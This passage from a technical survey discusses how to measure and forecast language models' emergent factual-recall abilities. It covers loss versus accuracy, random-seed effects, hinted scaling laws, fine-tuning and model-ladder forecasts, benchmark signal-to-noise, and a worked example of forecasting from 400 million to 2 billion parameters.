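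Berti and colleagues report that two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had almost the same loss in the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. One had trained on the new language alone, and the other on a mixture with 20% English. In Basque, the mixed version gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, but the other never rose in this way. Within 2,000 steps, the version without English had almost completely lost the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, while the mixed version kept over 94% of it.

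The survey overstates the conflict when it presents this as a direct contradiction of Du's team, who claimed that equal loss gives equal scores only when the training corpus, the tokens and the model design are the same. Elhady's team changed the corpus. The result from Elhady's team does rule out using a single loss threshold for models trained on different text, such as LMEnt and Pythia.

It also shows that a model can predict text well and still be unable to use a prompt, so a near-zero closed-book score from such a model would be a poor measure of the facts it had learned. Two models could also have almost equal loss and know different numbers of rare facts, because average loss covers every token and rare facts make up a tiny share of them.

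### Whether a smoother score is a better one

The jump in exact match still matters even if another measure rises smoothly. Hu and colleagues argue that people care about measures such as exact match, and that a smooth substitute doesn't explain why scores on those measures suddenly rise. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that loss improved in small models on all six tasks they examined, even where the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but this didn't let them predict when those scores would rise.

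The objection is a good one when the aim is to use the model. A person who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club gains nothing if the probability of "Oasis" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The objection is weaker when the aim is to find out what the model has learned, because that increase could be progress towards recalling the fact.

A second objection is that researchers may find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. BIG-Bench offers about 39 preferred measures, and someone who tries enough of them will probably find one that rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same concern about reported jumps. Around 220 tasks, 40 measures per task and 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations, so some will show a jump by chance.

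How scores are plotted can also affect the conclusion. Berti and colleagues note that Schaeffer's team plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale to show that it improved smoothly. Accuracy on some of the longer arithmetic answers still rose from below 10% for the smaller models to nearly 100% for the largest.

Choosing a smooth measure after testing can mislead researchers about factual recall. Hangya and colleagues found that the probability of the correct TriviaQA answer tended to fall during training while generated answers improved. A researcher who relied on that probability would have concluded that the models were getting worse. It is safest to choose the measure before testing and to check, on models with higher scores, that it rises with the share of correct answers.

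### The same training with different random seeds

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that some jumps come from comparing only one training run at each size. A random seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. In their experiments, runs that differed only in the seed often fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't.

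Researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. With only one run per size, a researcher could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

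The two groups remained visible when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The scoring rule therefore can't fully explain these jumps.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training many language models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so the researchers randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, then retrained each model with 80 different seeds. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most runs of the smaller model scored near 0% on the exam. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share exceeded 20%, all runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model consistently reached that level with a share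 of only 10%. At the same share, the smaller model's losses also formed two groups, and the difference from a single group was statistically significant.

The runs near 0% had failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, since random letters would have scored about 25%. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, and the experiment gives little evidence of how many facts each run had learned. None of the paper's main experiments requires models to recall facts in their own words.

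The result could still matter for closed-book tests, because small models often fail to answer in an acceptable format. If learning the format depends partly on the random seed, a single run can't establish the size at which models start to answer. The three smallest nanochat models all scored near zero, but this is weak evidence that every model of those sizes would. If each had an independent 50% chance of learning the format, all three would fail one time in eight.

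Luck in learning individual facts should matter much less. One run might learn a singer's birthplace and another the author of a novel, but such differences mostly cancel out over thousands of questions. Total scores would split into two widely separated groups only if something affected many answers at once, such as the answer format or the mechanism for looking up facts by name.

### Thresholds in learning facts

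The best evidence of a real threshold in factual recall is still the jump in recall in models trained on invented biographies mixed with web pages. Berti and colleagues cite it as evidence against the view that jumps come only from scoring, because it also appeared in the loss. But the jump depended on many facts being equally common.

Tests on a narrow subject might come closer to those conditions than TriviaQA does. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without solved examples, the models showed emergent abilities on only two tasks, a grammar task with nonsense words and the questions about Hindu mythology, which depend on memory. If texts about Hindu mythology mention many of the relevant facts about equally often, models might learn those facts at similar sizes. Counting how often each fact appears in the training text would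 test that explanation. Scoring the same answers by probability would show how much of the jump comes from the scoring rule.

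## Predicting when answers will appear

A developer who has trained only small models often wants to know whether a larger one will start answering questions. Scores on the floor are little help, because they fit many different curves. Suppose models with 100, 200 and 400 million parameters score 0.3%, 0.3% and 0.4%. Both of these invented curves fit those scores:

| Parameters | Curve A (%) | Curve B (%) |
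|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 400 million | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 billion | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion | 50.1 | 9.6 |

Curves A and B are both S-shaped and rise from 0.3% to about 50%. Curve A is steep, with its midpoint at 2 billion parameters, while curve B is gentler, with its midpoint at 20 billion. A straight line through the three small scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 0.5% at 2 billion, which is too low for either curve.

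Asking more questions would hardly help distinguish the curves. At 200 million parameters they differ by about 0.02 points, and a test would need roughly 200,000 questions to reduce its sampling error to about 0.01 points.

### Making the test easier by degrees

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get small models off the floor by giving them graded amounts of help. The amount of help is H, and H = 0 is the original test. They tried three kinds of hint, all of which need a correct worked solution to each problem:

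- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the first part of the solution, so H = 0.3 reveals the first 30%.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with some words hidden at random, so H = 0.3 leaves 30% of them visible.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger "teacher" model, which can see the solution, helps to choose each token. Language models give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and this method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's.

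For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solutions so that models couldn't just copy it. They then fitted one formula to the scores of all the small models at every hint level:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Smith and colleagues' formula, and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or parameter count. F is the floor, A is the ceiling, and L is the lower end of the S-curve. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they put in its C and set H to zero.

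The formula assumes that a hint of a given size always has the same effect as multiplying compute by a given factor. With invented values of 2 for β₁ and 6 for β₂, a hint of 0.5 adds 3 to the sum in brackets, as does raising C by 1.5, which takes about 32 times the compute. Scores from small models with hints can therefore substitute for scores from larger models without them, and they make it possible to estimate the slope, which floor scores alone can't determine.

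The most detailed test used Delphi, an open family of base models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Delphi models scored near zero until training reached 10²² operations. When given half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The researchers also tested 22 Qwen and Gemma models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions.

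| Forecast | Error without hints (points) | Error with hints (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median over all model families and tests | 21 | 4.3 |
| Largest Delphi model on GSM8K, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute | 13 | under 3 |
| Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters on AIME, from the two smallest models | 88 | 3.0 |

In the last case, the curve fitted without hints predicted a score close to 100%, but the model scored 12%. The average of the truncation and masking forecasts was more accurate than the fit without hints in 17 of 19 comparisons.

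These improvements are large, but they have weak points. On Delphi, truncation and masking were each far off when the target had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models. They missed in opposite directions, so averaging them worked well, but the errors may not cancel elsewhere. Logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points on Delphi, but this grew to 10.2 when the researchers used only the original training runs, mostly one per compute budget. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, in which the formula predicts a rise that never happens.

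### Hints for factual questions

None of the three benchmarks tests closed-book recall of simple facts. GSM8K and AIME test mathematics. HLE questions often need specialist knowledge, but the researchers supplied worked solutions to the ones they used. A question like "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" has no worked solution to reveal bit by bit. A tester could instead reveal more and more of the text that precedes the answer in an article, or supply a list of candidate bands and gradually shorten it.

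Not every hint would be informative. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that simply replaces the model's answer with the correct one with probability H. The hinted score is then

H + (1 − H) × score without hints

All models that score zero without hints get the same line, so these hints can't improve a forecast. A useful hint for the Boardwalk question has to help a model that has partly learned the fact more than it helps one that has never seen it.

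Logit mixing looks especially risky for recall. On AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels because their predictions were less confident, so the teacher's logits overrode them more easily. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed this. On a factual question, though, a teacher given the answer may determine the output by itself, and the hinted score would then mostly measure how easily the teacher's logits override the small model's.

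### Forecasting by fine-tuning

An earlier method uses fine-tuning as the help. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They plotted scores against pretraining loss and described each curve as a flat line followed by a straight rise:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

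E is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, that is, at an earlier stage of training, and more fine-tuning examples moved E further in that direction. Snell and colleagues modelled the shift as

E = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They fitted this to fine-tuned small models, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The result is a forecast of where models will start to improve without fine-tuning.

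They tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, a commonsense test and a grammar test, none of which is closed-book question answering. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, in some cases even when the predictions used only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. An error of 0.1 in loss can still mean a large error in the number of parameters. In the previous section's invented example of a loss threshold, a loss of 2.2 corresponded to 1.6 billion parameters, while losses of 2.3 and 2.1 would correspond to about 770 million and 3.9 billion.

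Fine-tuning can teach a model the answers to factual questions, so a developer would have to fine-tune and test it on different facts. The curve may also have no sharp bend to find, since few-shot TriviaQA scores rose smoothly as pretraining loss fell in the tests by Du and colleagues. Zero-shot scores could behave differently.

van Adrichem and colleagues treat fine-tuning and repeated sampling as other ways of adding a second variable to the fit. In their own comparison, repeated sampling generally beat a fit to ordinary scores but did worse than truncation and masking.

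### From size to loss to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, split the forecast into two steps. The first predicts the loss on the correct answers to a test from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

The second step uses an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each size trained for four lengths. They then forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The small models together took about 1% of the compute of the two large ones.

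Across eight multiple-choice tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the larger one. Predicting scores directly from model size and number of training tokens gave errors above 30 points. The tests used a format that suits small models, comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of having the model choose a letter.

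The second step fails if all the small models score near zero. When van Adrichem and colleagues tried the method on Delphi and GSM8K, it predicted scores near zero for the largest model and was off by 16 to 24 points. The loss kept falling, but nothing in the data connected a lower loss to a higher score. They also tried adding stronger models from other developers, as Will Held had done when he introduced Delphi. That fixed the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss then produced large errors in the score, because the largest Delphi model was in the range where the score rises steeply as the loss falls.

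### Signal and noise in knowledge tests

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-step method to TriviaQA and other tests where models write their own answers. It also measured how well each test separates models. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores of 25 models trained on different text, divided by the models' average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

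The first number in each table cell is for the test's usual score (exact match or accuracy), and the second is for the loss on the correct answer. The last column shows how often two 150-million-parameter models ranked in the same order as two 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same two corpora. Guessing the order at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Signal ÷ noise | Error in forecast for 13 billion parameters (%) | Same order at both sizes (%) |
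|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 / 61.8 | 2.5 / 0.5 | 68.3 / 85.3 |
| Jeopardy | 20.2 / 22.6 | 3.5 / 18.6 | 82.0 / 83.0 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 / 29.0 | 7.6 / 27.8 | 59.7 / 61.7 |
| MMLU | 9.8 / 35.9 | 4.3 / 0.4 | 89.0 / 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 / 7.0 | 38.6 / 5.9 | 46.0 / 76.7 |

TriviaQA scores can be predicted well. The forecast was off by about 2 points for a model that scored around 81%, and the signal-to-noise ratio was over 20 times that of GSM8K. The SQuAD test must have been open-book, since the same model scored about 87% on it.

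Loss had less noise relative to signal than the score did on all five tests, but on Jeopardy and SQuAD it was harder to forecast. An error in forecasting loss also isn't equivalent to an error in forecasting the score, because an accurate forecast of loss is useful only if loss tracks correct answers, and it didn't in Hangya and colleagues' zero-shot tests. Heineman and colleagues gave their models solved examples, which may explain why loss worked better in their tests. The examples also limit what these results show about zero-shot floors, because even Pythia's 160-million-parameter model scores about 4% on TriviaQA.

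### A competition to measure early progress

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi ran a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, to find tests that can detect progress early in training. Entrants received checkpoints from the first 200 billion training tokens of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, and submitted tests of scientific knowledge with 100 to 15,000 questions (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*).

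Half of an entry's score was for "signal quality", meaning how steadily and smoothly its curves rose. Another 40% depended on how much better a model did after training on science-rich text than after training on ordinary web pages. The last 10% was for ranking models consistently up to 1 trillion tokens.

Standard MMLU, where models pick a lettered option, scored 0.285 out of 1 for signal quality. A version that compares the probabilities of the full answers scored 0.959, so the lettered format caused much of the apparent lack of progress. WebQuestions, a common closed-book test set, scored only 0.477.

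TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), written by the competition's organisers and winners, reports that 128 teams registered and 12 submitted a valid entry. Two of the three winning teams replaced accuracy with a margin, which measures how much more probable the correct answer is than the wrong ones. The third, Shaikespear, tried a measure based on the probability of the correct answer alone. On a harder version of MMLU, this measure scored 0.63 overall, compared with 0.75 for plain accuracy.

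The teams that used margins, Morai and Noor, also kept only questions on which models had improved during training. Morai's selection raised its overall score from 0.72 to 0.801. This method is partly circular because the teams pick questions with rising curves and then get credit for the rise, although the organisers withheld some checkpoints to guard against this. It also makes the tests unsuitable for predicting a threshold, because the discarded questions include those that small models haven't begun to answer.

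### From 400 million parameters to 2 billion

Suppose a 400-million-parameter model scores 0.4% zero-shot on Natural Questions, or about 14 correct answers out of 3,610. The 95% range for its true rate is roughly 0.2% to 0.65%. The developer can conclude that the model answers a few questions correctly, and can reasonably expect a 2-billion-parameter model with at least as much training to do no worse.

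Past results are consistent with the larger model scoring anywhere from under 1% to about 20%. If scores grew at the average rate of the GPT-3 family, five times the parameters would double the score from 0.4% to 0.8%. At the faster rate among GPT-3's smaller models, it would reach about 1.3%. The nanochat models improved far more, from 0.3–0.4% at 561 million parameters to almost 20% at 1.9 billion, though with more training and on questions chosen because the corpus contained the answers. The 0.4% score alone is not a good reason to prefer either end of the range.

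The easiest next step is to test the same model with solved examples, and then with passages that contain the answers. If it fails even with the passages, its closed-book score is a poor measure of its factual knowledge. If examples raise the score to about 4%, the model is above the floor and better comparisons are available. QueryLM had a similar few-shot score at 400 million parameters and reached about 10% at 1.4 billion, under looser scoring. A first guess for the 2-billion-parameter model would then be around 10% with examples. Its zero-shot score would remain harder to predict, since that also depends on whether the model learns to answer in the right form.

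Training a model of intermediate size would help most with the zero-shot forecast. At 800 million parameters, curve A gives 1.7% and curve B gives 0.6%, a gap about four times the sampling error on Natural Questions. With 20 training tokens per parameter, this model would take 16% of the compute of the 2-billion-parameter one. Models with 100 and 200 million parameters would add only about another 1%, but they would probably score at the floor too. They would be useful mainly for fitting a trend in the margin between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and the developer would still need some models above the floor to convert that margin into a score.

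Sorting the questions by how often their answers appear in the training text could also narrow the forecast. If the 800-million-parameter model improves only on the most common facts, the number of questions in the next frequency band roughly indicates how much the score could rise at 2 billion. The developer could also repeat the 400-million-parameter run with new random seeds, each run taking 4% of the larger model's compute. If one run scores 0.4% and another 3%, the first score was partly bad luck, and the developer should forecast a range of outcomes for the larger model too.
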